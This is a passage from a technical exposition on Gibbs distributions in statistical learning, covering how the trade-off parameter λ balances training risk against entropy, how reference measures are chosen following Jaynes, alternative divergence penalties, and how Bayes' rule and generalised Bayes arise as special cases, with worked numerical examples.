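The table follows the same four hypotheses as before, A to D, whose training risks are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50.

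| λ | Probability of A | Probability of D | Average risk | Entropy (nats) | dR/dλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 92.4% | 0.0% | 0.054 | 0.269 | 0.44 |
| 0.05 | 72.7% | 0.0% | 0.065 | 0.611 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 58.8% | 0.7% | 0.083 | 0.859 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 46.1% | 4.9% | 0.123 | 1.139 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 34.3% | 13.9% | 0.180 | 1.331 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 29.7% | 18.9% | 0.207 | 1.371 | 0.03 |

Raising λ from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the average risk by 0.0042 and the entropy by 0.0400 nats. The ratio is 0.105 of risk per nat, which is halfway between the two values of λ, as expected.

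As the distribution spreads out, each additional nat of entropy raises average risk by more. Moving from all the probability on A to the distribution at λ = 0.02 adds 0.269 nats and raises average risk by 0.004, or 0.014 per nat. Moving from λ = 1 to the uniform distribution adds only 0.015 nats but raises average risk by 0.030, or about 2 per nat. The curve of average risk against entropy therefore gets steeper as entropy increases, and its slope at each point is λ.

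An individual hypothesis whose training risk is λ higher than another's is $1/e$ times, or about 37%, as probable. One whose risk is 2.3λ higher is about a tenth as probable. Because λ is a difference in risk, it has the same units as the loss. If the taxi learner measures squared errors in cents instead of euros, every risk becomes 10,000 times larger, and λ must be 10,000 times larger to give the same distribution.

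Changing λ doesn't require solving the problem again. Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola show that raising a Gibbs density to a power and renormalising gives another Gibbs distribution for the same risk with a different λ. Squaring the four probabilities at λ = 0.1 and rescaling them to add up to one gives 72.7% for A, the value in the row for λ = 0.05. Perlaza and colleagues considered a learner who solves the problem once and then uses the solution as the reference for a second round, hoping to get closer to the best hypotheses. Two rounds at λ = 0.1 give the same distribution as one round at λ = 0.05, so the second round has no advantage over choosing a smaller λ at the start.

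### When λ approaches zero

As λ falls, the Gibbs distribution concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training risk. *Convergence rates of Gibbs measures with degenerate minimum* (Bras, 2021) states this under few assumptions. For any ε > 0, the probability of a training risk at least ε above the lowest possible goes to zero as λ does, provided the Gibbs distribution exists for some λ. This happens because the exponential penalty eventually outweighs any advantage in numbers that the worse hypotheses have.

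For each λ, Perlaza and colleagues take the set of hypotheses whose training risk is at or below the average risk of the Gibbs distribution. As λ falls, this average falls, so the set can only shrink. They also prove that the set for a given λ has a higher probability at that λ than at any larger one, because lowering λ always moves probability from higher risks to lower ones and so raises the probability that the risk is under any fixed threshold.

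However, a random draw can become less likely to have risk at or below the *current* average as λ decreases, because that average also falls. In the four-hypothesis example, the average risk is exactly 0.10, the same as B's risk, at λ = 0.1405. At slightly higher values of λ, A and B are both at or below the average, with a combined probability of 89%. At slightly lower values, only A is, with a probability of 52%. The distribution barely changes between these values, but the average falls below B's risk.

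Their limit theorem also needs a condition. The probability of the hypotheses with risk at or below the average approaches one as λ goes to zero if the best hypotheses together have positive probability under the reference, as they do on a finite list. The theorem fails for a continuous weight with a single best value. If $L(w) = w^2$, for example, the Gibbs distribution is a Gaussian centred on zero with variance λ/2, and its average risk is also λ/2. The weights with risk at or below the average are those within one standard deviation of zero, so their probability is 68% at every λ. The distribution still concentrates around zero as λ falls, but the average risk falls too, so the range of weights that meet it shrinks at the same rate.

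If several hypotheses in a finite list tie for the lowest risk, they get equal shares of the probability in the limit. With continuous weights, the shares depend on how flat the risk is around each minimum. Bras recounts Hwang's 1980 theorem that, for a finite number of curved minima, each share is proportional to one over the square root of the determinant of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In one dimension, a minimum twice as wide as another gets two thirds of the probability. In 100 dimensions, a minimum 10% wider in every direction gets 99.99%, because $1.1^{100}$ is about 13,800.

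The best hypotheses may also form a continuous curve or surface. *Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) uses the result for this case, in which probability concentrates on the surface and the curvature across it determines how probability spreads along it. For example, suppose a predictor $w_1w_2x$ should output $x$, and its risk is $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$. Every pair with $w_1w_2 = 1$ has zero risk, from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1). For a given $w_1$, the risk equals $w_1^2(w_2 - 1/w_1)^2$, so the width of the range of good values for $w_2$ is proportional to $1/w_1$. If both weights must lie between 0.1 and 10, the stretch of the curve from $w_1 = 1$ to 2 gets the same probability as the stretch from 5 to 10, which is more than four times as long.

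### When λ grows

As λ grows, entropy dominates and the training data matter less and less. Perlaza and colleagues prove that if the reference is a probability distribution, the Gibbs distribution converges to it as λ goes to infinity. The reference over the four hypotheses is uniform, so the probability of each approaches 25% and the average risk slowly approaches 0.2375. For large λ, the average risk is about its value under the reference minus 1/λ times the variance of the risk under the reference. At λ = 1 this estimate is 0.206, and the exact value is 0.207.

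They also give an exact formula for how much average risk the learner saves by moving away from the reference $m$:

$$E_m[L] - E_{q^*}[L] = \lambda\,\big(\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,q^*) + \mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,m)\big).$$

At λ = 0.1 the two relative entropies are 1.019 and 0.527 nats, so the saving is 0.155, which is indeed 0.2375 − 0.0829.

If the reference is the uniform measure on an unbounded weight space, the solution does not approach a probability distribution as λ grows. For $L(w) = w^2$, it is a Gaussian that keeps widening. With losses that grow slowly, the solution can stop existing at a finite λ. Perlaza and colleagues show that if a Gibbs distribution exists at one λ, it also exists at every smaller one, so there is at most one cut-off. For example, with a single weight and the risk $\log(1 + w^2)$, a form used to make outliers count for less, the density is proportional to $(1 + w^2)^{-1/\lambda}$,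 which has a finite integral only for λ below 2.

### Number against quality

Between the two limits, the most probable kind of hypothesis need not be the best kind. Suppose one hypothesis has a training risk of 0 and a million others have a risk of 0.2. The good one is always the most probable single hypothesis, but its share of the total is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^6\,e^{-0.2/\lambda}} .$$

| λ | Share of the good hypothesis | Average risk |
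|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 99.8% | 0.0004 |
| 0.0125 | 89.9% | 0.020 |
| 0.0145 | 49.4% | 0.101 |
| 0.0170 | 11.4% | 0.177 |
| 0.0200 | 2.2% | 0.196 |

Doubling λ from 0.01 to 0.02 takes the learner from almost always drawing the perfect hypothesis to almost never drawing it. Spreading the weight evenly over a million other hypotheses raises entropy by log 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats and average risk by 0.2, which is 0.0145 of risk per nat. Since λ is the most average risk the learner will accept for each extra nat, the switch happens around λ = 0.0145.

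Ice melts for a similar reason. The Boltzmann distribution has energy in place of training risk and $kT$ in place of λ. The ordered arrangements of ice have lower energy, but liquid water has vastly more arrangements, so a small change in temperature around the melting point turns one into the other.

Perlaza and colleagues analyse the general case, in which a good set of hypotheses has risk 0 and all the others have risk 1. If the good set has a probability $Q$ below one half under the reference, the variance of the risk peaks at $\lambda = 1/\log((1-Q)/Q)$. The rarer the good set, the smaller λ must be before most draws come from it. With a gap of 0.2 between the two risks and $Q$ of about one in a million, the peak is again at λ = 0.0145. There the average risk changes fastest, by about 0.048 for each change of 0.001 in λ. A user who lowers λ from a high value will therefore see the quality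 of individual draws become more erratic before it becomes reliably good. The standard deviation of the risk is 0.029 at λ = 0.02, 0.1 at λ = 0.0145, and 0.009 at λ = 0.01.

### Each weight adds λ/2

For continuous weights near a minimum, the effect of λ has a simple formula. Suppose there are $b$ weights and the training risk rises from its minimum as

$$L(w) = L_{\min} + \sum_{k=1}^{b} a_k^2\,(w_k - \bar w_k)^2 ,$$

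where $\bar w_k$ is the best value of weight $k$ and $a_k$ measures how sharply the data determine it. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the weights are independent under the Gibbs distribution. Each has a density proportional to $\exp(-a_k^2(w_k - \bar w_k)^2/\lambda)$, a Gaussian with variance $\lambda/(2a_k^2)$. The average risk that weight $k$ adds is therefore

$$a_k^2 \times \frac{\lambda}{2a_k^2} = \frac{\lambda}{2},$$

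whatever the value of $a_k$. All $b$ weights together add $\lambda b/2$.

With λ = 0.02, a weight with $a_k = 1$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 and one with $a_k = 10$ has a standard deviation of 0.01. Each adds 0.01 to the average risk. Every weight adds the same amount, so a weight that the data barely determine has to vary more. This makes the method useful for measuring uncertainty, because the weights that vary most are the ones that matter least on the training data, and some of them may matter a great deal on other inputs.

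The formula agrees with the derivatives above. The risk from one weight has variance $\lambda^2/2$, so $\mathrm{Var}(L)/\lambda^2$ is $b/2$ for $b$ weights. The entropy rises with $\lambda$ at the rate $b/(2\lambda)$, so doubling $\lambda$ adds about 0.347 nats per weight.

In the taxi problem, the training risk equals $1 + \tfrac{14}{3}(s - 2)^2$, where $s = w_1 + w_2$. At λ = 0.1, $s$ has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the average risk is 1.05. If the user also limits the difference $w_1 - w_2$ to between −2 and 2, the difference is spread evenly over that range and adds nothing to the risk. There are two weights, but $b$ is 1 because it counts only the directions in which the risk is curved. *First-order Γ-expansion for entropic optimal transport with non-degenerate costs* (2026) proves a matching result for optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the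 least cost. Near λ = 0, the normalising constant in that problem is proportional to $\lambda^{k/2}$, where $k$ is the number of curved directions, which corresponds to an average excess risk of $\lambda k/2$.

The weight spreads out more where the second derivative of the risk vanishes at the minimum than it does at a quadratic minimum. If the risk rises as the fourth power of the distance from the best value, Bras's results give a spread proportional to $\lambda^{1/4}$ instead of $\lambda^{1/2}$, so dividing $\lambda$ by 100 narrows the distribution by a factor of 3.2 instead of 10. Such a weight adds $\lambda/4$ to the average risk instead of $\lambda/2$.

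The average is also a poor guide to the best hypotheses the learner might draw. The excess risk of a draw (its risk above the minimum) is λ/2 times a chi-squared variable with $b$ degrees of freedom. The chance of drawing a hypothesis with less than half the average excess is 52% with one weight, 11% with ten and about seven in a million with 100. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, showed that if a user takes $N$ draws at a fixed λ and keeps the best, its excess risk falls only as $N^{-2/b}$. With 20 weights, reducing that excess tenfold takes ten billion times as many draws, whereas dividing λ by ten reduces the average excess tenfold.

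A small λ also makes sampling harder. Kontoyiannis and Meyn study Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise whose strength depends on λ. After a long enough run, its positions follow the Gibbs distribution. But to move from one low-risk region to another, it has to cross a barrier of higher risk, and the time this takes grows roughly as exp(h/λ), where h is the barrier's height. For a barrier of 0.1, halving λ from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies the time by about 150. Kontoyiannis and Meyn's experiments show that such formulas can be numerically unreliable, but the formulas explain why a user can't choose a tiny λ and expect to sample all the low-risk regions.

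### The same λ in networks of different sizes

Each weight adds λ/2 to the average risk, so the same λ has a larger effect in a larger network. Suppose λ = 0.0001 works well for a network with 1,000 weights, where it adds 0.05 to the average risk. In a network with a million weights, the formula gives an increase of 50, while a classifier that always gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% has a log loss of only 2.3. The quadratic approximation holds only near the minimum, so 50 is not a reliable estimate, but it does imply that the distribution would leave the region where the network fits the data. To keep the increase at 0.05, the user has to lower λ to 0.0000001.

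The number of weight settings also matters more relative to their risk in a larger network. Suppose one minimum has a risk of 0 and another has a risk of 0.01 but is twice as wide in every direction. With $b$ weights, the second has $2^b$ times the volume, so the two are equally probable when λ = 0.01/($b$ log 2). This is 0.0014 for ten weights and 0.000014 for 1,000. At λ = 0.0001, a network with ten weights is almost certainly in the lower-risk minimum, while one with 1,000 weights is almost certainly in the wider one.

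Setting $\lambda = c/b$, where $b$ is the number of weights, removes most of this dependence. The objective becomes the average risk minus $c$ times the entropy per weight. The increase in average risk is then $c/2$ for a network of any size, and the two minima in the example are equally probable at $c = 0.0144$ for any $b$.

The remaining difficulty is that $b$ is not simply the number of weights. With squared loss, one output and $n$ training examples that the network fits perfectly, the risk curves in at most $n$ directions, because each example constrains one combination of small changes to the weights. A network with a million weights and 10,000 examples has at most 10,000 directions that each add λ/2 to the average risk. In the remaining directions, at least 990,000 of them, the risk rises more slowly than quadratically or not at all, and only the limits on the weights or the reference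 measure keep the distribution from spreading indefinitely.

Those limits also cap what a weakly determined weight can add to the average risk. A weight with $a_k = 1$ that must stay within 1 of its best value adds at most 1/3, the value for a uniform distribution over that range. As λ rises, more weights reach their caps and the average risk climbs more slowly than $\lambda b/2$. The formula is therefore most accurate at small λ, and users with large networks still have to measure the average risk at several values of λ to find one that keeps it within the tolerance.

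## Spread measured against what: the reference measure

For a die or a finite list of hypotheses, "as spread out as possible" has a clear meaning because entropy counts every item equally. For a continuous weight $w$, differential entropy instead counts equal lengths of the $w$ axis equally, and that axis depends on the choice of parameters. Two people who describe the same predictors with different parameters can therefore maximise entropy under the same limit on average training risk and get different distributions.

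### Changing the variable

Let $u = g(w)$, where $g$ is smooth and increasing. A small interval contains the same probability under either description, so the density of $u$ is the density of $w$ divided by $g'(w)$. Averaging minus the logarithm gives

$$H_u = H_w + E_q[\log g'(w)] .$$

If $g$ is curved, the last term depends on $q$ and can reverse the ranking of two distributions. For example, if $w$ is a positive weight and $u = \log w$, the uniform distribution on 0 to 1 has an entropy of 0 in terms of $w$, and the uniform distribution on 1 to 3 has an entropy of 0.693. In terms of $u$, their entropies are 1 and 0.045.

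A simpler version of the taxi problem illustrates the effect on learning. It has one positive weight, the price $w$ per kilometre, and every trip cost exactly two euros a kilometre. The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual fares, so predicting double the fare is as bad as predicting half. The training risk is then $L(w) = (\log(w/2))^2$. We limit the average risk to 0.25.

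Maximising the entropy of $\log w$ gives a Gaussian for $\log w$, centred on $\log 2$ with variance $\lambda/2$. Maximising the entropy of $w$ gives a density proportional to the same exponential, but per unit of $w$ rather than per unit of $\log w$. Converting it to a density for $\log w$ multiplies it by $w$, which gives another Gaussian with variance $\lambda/2$, centred $\lambda/2$ higher. The limit of 0.25 requires $\lambda = 0.5$ in the first case and $\lambda = 0.414$ in the second.

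| | Entropy of log w maximised | Entropy of w maximised |
|---|---|---|
| Average training risk | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Median price per km | 2.00 | 2.46 |
| Probability of a price above 2 | 50% | 67.5% |
| Entropy of log w (nats) | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| Entropy of w (nats) | 1.419 | 1.532 |

Each distribution has the higher entropy when measured on its own scale. On the $w$ axis, the interval from 2 to 4 is twice as long as the one from 1 to 2, so higher prices take up more of the axis. On the $\log w$ axis, the two intervals are equally long. The data are the same in both columns and give no reason to prefer either axis.

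### Jaynes's invariant measure

Jaynes argued in 1968 that the formula $-\int q\log q\,dw$ is itself at fault. Shannon's uniqueness theorem covers only discrete distributions, and the integral "is not the result of any derivation". Jaynes had already derived a replacement in the published Brandeis lectures of 1963, by starting from a discrete list of points and making it finer.

Put $n$ points on the axis, and let $m(w)$ be the density of points near $w$, scaled so that it integrates to one. Neighbouring points are then about $1/(n\,m(w))$ apart, so each point carries a probability of about $q(w)/(n\,m(w))$. Shannon's formula for the list becomes

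$$-\int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{n\,m(w)}\,dw = \log n - \int q(w)\log\frac{q(w)}{m(w)}\,dw .$$

The term $\log n$ grows without limit as the list gets finer, but it is the same for every $q$, so Jaynes dropped it. What remains is minus the relative entropy of $q$ with respect to $m$. If we change the variable, both $q$ and $m$ are divided by the same $g'(w)$, which cancels. The Gibbs distribution becomes

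$$q^*(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\,m(w)\,e^{-L(w)/\lambda},$$

and it describes the same beliefs whichever parameter we use. With $m(w) \propto 1/w$, for example, we get the first column of the table even if we do the whole calculation in terms of $w$.

A computer can store only a finite list of numbers. The 32-bit floating-point format has 8,388,608 numbers from 1 up to 2, and the same number from 2 up to 4 and from 4 up to 8. Their density falls roughly as $1/w$, so maximising discrete entropy over storable prices would give approximately the first column. But engineers chose that spacing for numerical accuracy, so it is poor evidence about how taxi fares are distributed.

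This example illustrates a difficulty that Jaynes conceded. The formula is invariant once we have $m$, but it doesn't determine $m$. If we know only that $w$ lies between two limits, the maximum entropy distribution is $m$, rescaled to integrate to one. So $m$ describes "complete ignorance" of $w$, and finding it is the old problem of the principle of indifference, now for a continuous variable.

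### Finding the measure from symmetries

Jaynes proposed to define our ignorance about a problem by the changes to the problem that leave that ignorance the same. If a change produces a problem that looks exactly the same to us, we should assign the same prior in both. This replaces the older principle's indifference between events with indifference between problems.

Suppose two observers estimate the rate $r$ of a random event with clocks that run at different speeds, so that one observer's rate is $c$ times the other's. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they should use the same function $f$ as a prior. The two priors must also assign the same probability to the same physical range of rates, which requires $f(r) = c\,f(cr)$ for every $c$. The only solution is $f(r) \propto 1/r$, which is uniform in $\log r$. By the same reasoning, complete ignorance of a position gives a uniform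 measure, because moving the origin should change nothing.

The symmetry is less obvious for an unknown probability of success $\theta$. Jaynes imagined a population whose members hold conflicting beliefs about $\theta$ and all receive the same new piece of evidence. Bayes' theorem adds the same constant to everyone's log-odds, $\log(\theta/(1-\theta))$. A population in total confusion should look the same afterwards, so its beliefs must be uniform in the log-odds, with a density in $\theta$ proportional to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$. With this prior, the posterior mean after $r$ successes in $n$ trials is $r/n$, provided there has been at least one success and one failure. The uniform prior of Bayes and Laplace gives $(r+1)/(n+2)$.

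In Jaynes's example, one sample of an unlabelled compound has dissolved in water. Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next sample will dissolve, while a chemist would be nearly certain. The log-odds measure puts nearly all the weight on values of $\theta$ near 0 or 1, and so leads to the chemist's conclusion.

In the taxi example, someone who knows nothing about the currency or the unit of distance should use $1/w$, which selects the first column. A passenger who knows that a kilometre costs neither two cents nor two thousand euros already knows something about the scale. Jaynes accepted that no realistic problem has an exact symmetry of this kind, and regarded the measure as a starting point to which maximum entropy adds the real prior information.

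The method determines $m$ completely only if the problem has enough symmetries. When a position $\mu$ and a scale $\sigma$ are both unknown, ignorance of both gives $1/\sigma$, but ignorance of the scale alone gives $k(\mu)/\sigma$, where $k$ can be any function of $\mu$. Jaynes therefore limited the method to problems whose statement suggests a definite group of transformations, and left open whether other approaches might do as well. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), the online version of a chapter in his posthumous textbook, still describes the translation of prior information into probabilities as the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

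Ignorance measures also have infinite total mass, so a Gibbs distribution built on one may not exist. If the taxi learner uses ordinary squared loss, the risk stays finite as the price $w$ approaches zero. Near zero, $e^{-L/\lambda}/w$ therefore behaves like a constant divided by $w$, so its integral is infinite and the learner has no Gibbs distribution relative to the measure derived from symmetry.

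### When no distribution is the most spread out

The two-weight taxi problem has no Gibbs distribution under a uniform measure, because the training risk is constant along straight lines. The same thing happens along curves in the network $f(x) = vwx$ that should output $x$, because its training risk, $L(v, w) = (vw - 1)^2$, depends only on the product $p = vw$. For a fixed $v$, we have $dw = dp/|v|$, and the normaliser becomes

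$$Z = \int\frac{dv}{|v|}\int e^{-(p-1)^2/\lambda}\,dp = \sqrt{\pi\lambda}\int\frac{dv}{|v|} .$$

The remaining integral diverges both near $v = 0$ and at large $v$. With λ = 0.1, restricting $|v|$ to between 0.1 and 10 gives $Z$ = 5.2. Widening the range to between 0.01 and 100 gives 10.3, another factor of ten on each side gives 15.5, and $Z$ keeps growing without limit as the range widens. The same calculation works for any loss that depends on the weights only through their product, so choosing a different λ doesn't help.

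The failure also shows up in the entropy. In terms of $s = \log|v|$ and $p$, the area element $dv\,dw$ is $ds\,dp$. Suppose $p$ has any distribution that meets the risk limit and $s$ is spread evenly from $-T$ to $T$. Doubling $T$ adds 0.693 nats to the entropy and leaves the average risk unchanged, so the entropy has no maximum.

For a general reference measure $m$, the finite normaliser that Perlaza and colleagues require is

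$$\int e^{-L(w)/\lambda}\,dm(w) < \infty .$$

A reference probability distribution always meets this condition, because the loss is never negative, so the exponential and its average are at most 1.

With independent Gaussian references of mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for $v$ and $w$, a common kind of prior in Bayesian neural networks, the two-weight network has $Z \approx 0.08$ at λ = 0.1. But the reference now determines the relative sizes of $v$ and $w$. Among settings with $vw = 1$, about 89% of the probability is on values of $|v|$ between 0.5 and 2, compared with 29% if the standard deviation is 10. More training data would determine the product more precisely but would not change either figure.

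A reference can also rule hypotheses out completely. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asymmetry of the Relative Entropy in the Regularization of Empirical Risk Minimization* that hypotheses outside the support of the reference keep zero probability whatever the training data. A taxi learner whose reference covers only prices up to 1.50 euros can never learn that the price is 2 euros.

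### Weights and functions

Users care about the functions a network computes, and a uniform distribution over its weights is usually far from uniform over those functions. If $v$ and $w$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, their product has a 33% chance of being within 0.1 of zero, compared with 10% if the product were uniform on the same interval. With three such weights, the chance is 60%. So even before seeing any data, a learner with the most spread-out distribution over weights favours nearly flat functions, and it favours them more strongly in a deeper network.

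Networks of ReLU units can be rescaled like the product $vw$. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying all the weights into the unit by a positive number $c$ multiplies its output by $c$, and dividing the weights out of it by $c$ cancels the change. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this symmetry to construct networks that compute the same function at arbitrarily sharper minima, and concluded that most definitions of flatness cannot directly explain why networks predict new data well. *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (2024) reports a similar result for networks without ReLU units. In the two-weight network, the largest second derivative of the risk over all directions is 4 at the setting (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both settings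 compute $f(x) = x$.

Sharpness and entropy behave differently under rescaling. In the two-weight network, rescaling stretches one axis as much as it shrinks the other, so a distribution moved along the curve keeps its entropy. Entropy does change when a unit has more incoming weights than outgoing ones. If a unit has 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, multiplying the incoming ones by 1.1 and dividing the outgoing ones by 1.1 multiplies volume by $1.1^{90}$, or about 5,300. This adds 8.6 nats of entropy without changing any prediction. Under a uniform measure, the learner can repeat this step without limit.

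Jaynes's replacement formula does not prevent this. It makes the answer independent of how we label the settings, but rescaling moves probability to different settings, and relative entropy stays the same only if the move also leaves $m$ unchanged. We could look for such a measure, as Jaynes did for rates. For this unit, we can multiply the uniform measure by either the length of the incoming weight vector to the power −90 or the length of the outgoing vector to the power 90. The two resulting measures make different functions more probable, and the symmetry gives no reason to prefer either. A layer of 100 such units with shared inputs and outputs has 11,000 weights (100 × 100 incoming and 100 × 10 outgoing), but only 100 rescalings to constrain the measure.

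Fixing the size of each weight vector removes the freedom but requires a similar choice. *The source of prior distributions* discusses three parameters restricted to half the surface of a sphere so that each hypothesis appears only once. Half the surface of a cube would also include each hypothesis once, but a uniform density there gives a different prior. It puts about five times as much probability per unit of solid angle, measured from the centre, near the corners as at the middle of a face. The sphere is the natural choice if rotating the parameters leaves the problem unchanged, but weights attached to inputs such as distance and duration have no such symmetry.

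One can also measure spread over functions directly, as Denker and Wittner did when they counted the functions a network can compute. Any reference $m$ over weights determines a reference over functions, which gives each function the total $m$ of the weight settings that compute it. Since the training risk depends only on the function, the Gibbs distribution over weights implies a Gibbs distribution over functions with this reference and the same λ. For the product of two weights between −1 and 1, the reference over functions puts 33% of its mass within 0.1 of zero. For a large network nobody can write this reference down, because that would require adding up all the weight settings that compute each function, so users have to judge it by sampling weights and looking at the predictions.

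### Other measures of departure

Replacing relative entropy with another penalty changes the shape of the solution but still requires a reference. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, study the penalties known as f-divergences,

$$D_f(q\,\|\,m) = E_m\!\left[f\!\left(\frac{q}{m}\right)\right],$$

where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. Choosing $f(u) = u\log u - u + 1$ gives relative entropy. If $f$ is strictly convex and smooth, and a suitable constant $\beta$ exists, the solution satisfies $f'(q/m) = -(\beta + L)/\lambda$, with $\beta$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For relative entropy, $f'$ is the logarithm, which gives the Gibbs exponential.

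The table compares five penalties on the four hypotheses A to D, whose training risks are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50. The reference is uniform, and λ differs between rows so that every distribution has an average risk of 0.083.

| Penalty | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 58.8% | 35.7% | 4.8% | 0.7% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 64.7% | 29.0% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Hellinger | 66.6% | 27.1% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
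| Reversed relative entropy | 74.1% | 18.6% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Chi-squared | 52.5% | 42.9% | 4.6% | 0% |

With the reversed relative entropy, $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,q)$, D's larger share is offset by more concentration on A, which keeps the average risk equal. Under the chi-squared penalty, probability falls linearly with risk until it reaches zero. The general formula would make D's probability negative here, so the theorem doesn't apply and the figures come from solving the small problem directly. Daunas and colleagues leave open whether solutions exist in general when their conditions fail.

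With a probability reference, relative entropy is guaranteed a solution, but some of these penalties are not. Suppose three weights have a uniform reference on a ball of radius 1, and the training risk $L$ is the squared distance from the centre. Reversed relative entropy gives the density $\lambda/(\beta + L)$, whose integral can never exceed 3λ, so for λ below 1/3 no $\beta$ makes it integrate to one. At λ = 0.1, the learner does best by spreading 30% of the probability over the ball and putting the remaining 70% on the single setting at the centre, which defeats the purpose of keeping many hypotheses. Daunas and colleagues show that relative entropy and the Hellinger divergence have a solution for every positive λ.

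They also prove that switching from one such penalty to another is equivalent to keeping the original penalty and transforming the risk. For example, reversed relative entropy gives the same distribution as ordinary relative entropy with $L$ replaced by $\lambda\log(\beta + L)$, which shrinks the differences in risk between bad hypotheses. In their numerical example, the Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger penalties did better than either form of relative entropy. Choosing a penalty therefore partly means choosing how much a large error should count, and the reference measure $m$ must still be chosen separately.

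## Bayes' rule as one setting of the trade-off

The Gibbs distribution depends on the loss, the reference measure and λ. One combination of the three gives exactly the Bayesian posterior, so maximising entropy and applying Bayes' rule can produce the same distribution.

### The posterior as a Gibbs distribution

Suppose that each hypothesis $w$ gives the correct answer for example $i$ a probability $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$, and that the examples are independent given $w$. If the loss is minus the logarithm of this probability, the training risk is the average negative log-likelihood:

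$$L(w) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

Now use the learner's prior $\pi$ as the reference measure and set λ = 1/n. The exponential factor becomes the likelihood,

$$e^{-L(w)/\lambda} = e^{-nL(w)} = \prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

and the Gibbs distribution becomes

$$q^*(w) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(y_i \mid x_i, w),$$

which is Bayes' rule. The normaliser $Z$ is the probability that the learner gave to all the training answers together before seeing them, a quantity known as the marginal likelihood.

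When $\lambda = 1/n$, multiplying the objective by $n$ gives the negative log-likelihood of the whole data set, averaged over $q$, plus $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. Variational inference, a standard way to approximate posteriors that are too complicated to compute, minimises this sum over a simple family of distributions such as Gaussians. Minimising $E_q[L] - \lambda H(q)$ over the same family at $\lambda = 1/n$ is variational inference with a uniform prior over the weights.

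The value 1/n shrinks as data arrive. If λ is fixed instead, more data in the same proportions don't change the learner's distribution. For example, 14 heads in 20 tosses of a coin and 1,400 heads in 2,000 give the same average training risk $L$, and so the same distribution over the coin's bias.

### Temperature

The Gibbs distribution is proportional to the likelihood raised to the power $1/T$, times the prior, where $T = \lambda n$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ this distribution is the Bayesian posterior. At $T = 0.1$ each example counts ten times, and at $T = 10$ each counts as a tenth of an example.

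If a coin lands heads 14 times in 20 tosses and the learner starts with a uniform prior over the coin's probability of heads, θ, then the learner's distribution over θ is proportional to $\theta^{14/T}(1-\theta)^{6/T}$.

| T | λ | Mean of θ | Standard deviation | Probability that θ > 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.698 | 0.032 | over 99.99% |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.682 | 0.097 | 96.1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.600 | 0.219 | 67.2% |

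Bayes' rule gives the first row for 140 heads in 200 tosses, and would give the last row for 1.4 heads in 2 tosses.

Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$ only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood. For squared error and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it corresponds to $T = 2\sigma^2$, as it did for linear predictors, because the negative log-likelihood of an example is its squared error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. If the noise in taxi fares has a variance of 1.5, then $T = 3$, so λ = 1 for the three night trips and λ = 0.003 for a thousand trips.

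### Losses that are not likelihoods

Generalised Bayes keeps the formula but lets the user choose any loss. Most papers on it write the distribution as $\pi(w)\,e^{-\eta nL(w)}$, up to normalisation, and call $\eta = 1/T$ the learning rate. Tong Zhang studied this distribution in 2006 and left η as a free parameter. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argued that it is a valid update of beliefs about the hypothesis with the lowest true risk. Their main requirement is coherence, which means that updating on one batch of data and then on another must give the same result as updating on both at once. They proved that, within a broad class of divergences, only relative entropy to the prior meets this requirement.

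Coherence requires a fixed $T$, so λ must be inversely proportional to the size of each batch, as in the case of the organisations that pass on Gibbs distributions instead of sharing data.

A user who doesn't specify a likelihood can build a distribution over the quantity of interest alone. *Bayesian Stacking via Proper Scoring Rule Optimization Using a Gibbs Posterior* (Wadsworth and Niemi, 2025) uses such a distribution to combine competing forecasts of US flu hospital admissions. Each hypothesis is a set of weights on the forecasts, and the loss is a score for the combined forecast. The combined forecast often beat both equal weighting and Bayesian model averaging.

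Whether such a distribution expresses beliefs is disputed. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, show that it is an ordinary posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. 0–1 loss with two possible labels unexpectedly meets this condition. Whatever the hypothesis predicts, one label has loss 0 and the other has loss 1, so the sum of $e^{-\text{loss}/T}$ over the labels is always $1 + e^{-1/T}$. Generalised Bayes with this loss is therefore ordinary Bayes for a model in which each label is wrong with probability $1/(1 + e^{1/T})$. This probability is 27% at $T = 1$, and a user who expects 1% of labels to be wrong would set $T = 0.22$.

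The hinge loss of support vector machines, $\max(0,\, 1 - yf)$ for a label $y$ of ±1 and an output $f$, fails the test. At $T = 1$ the two exponentials sum to 0.74 when $f = 0$ and 1.14 when $f = 1$, and no factor that depends only on the data makes the sums equal for every hypothesis.

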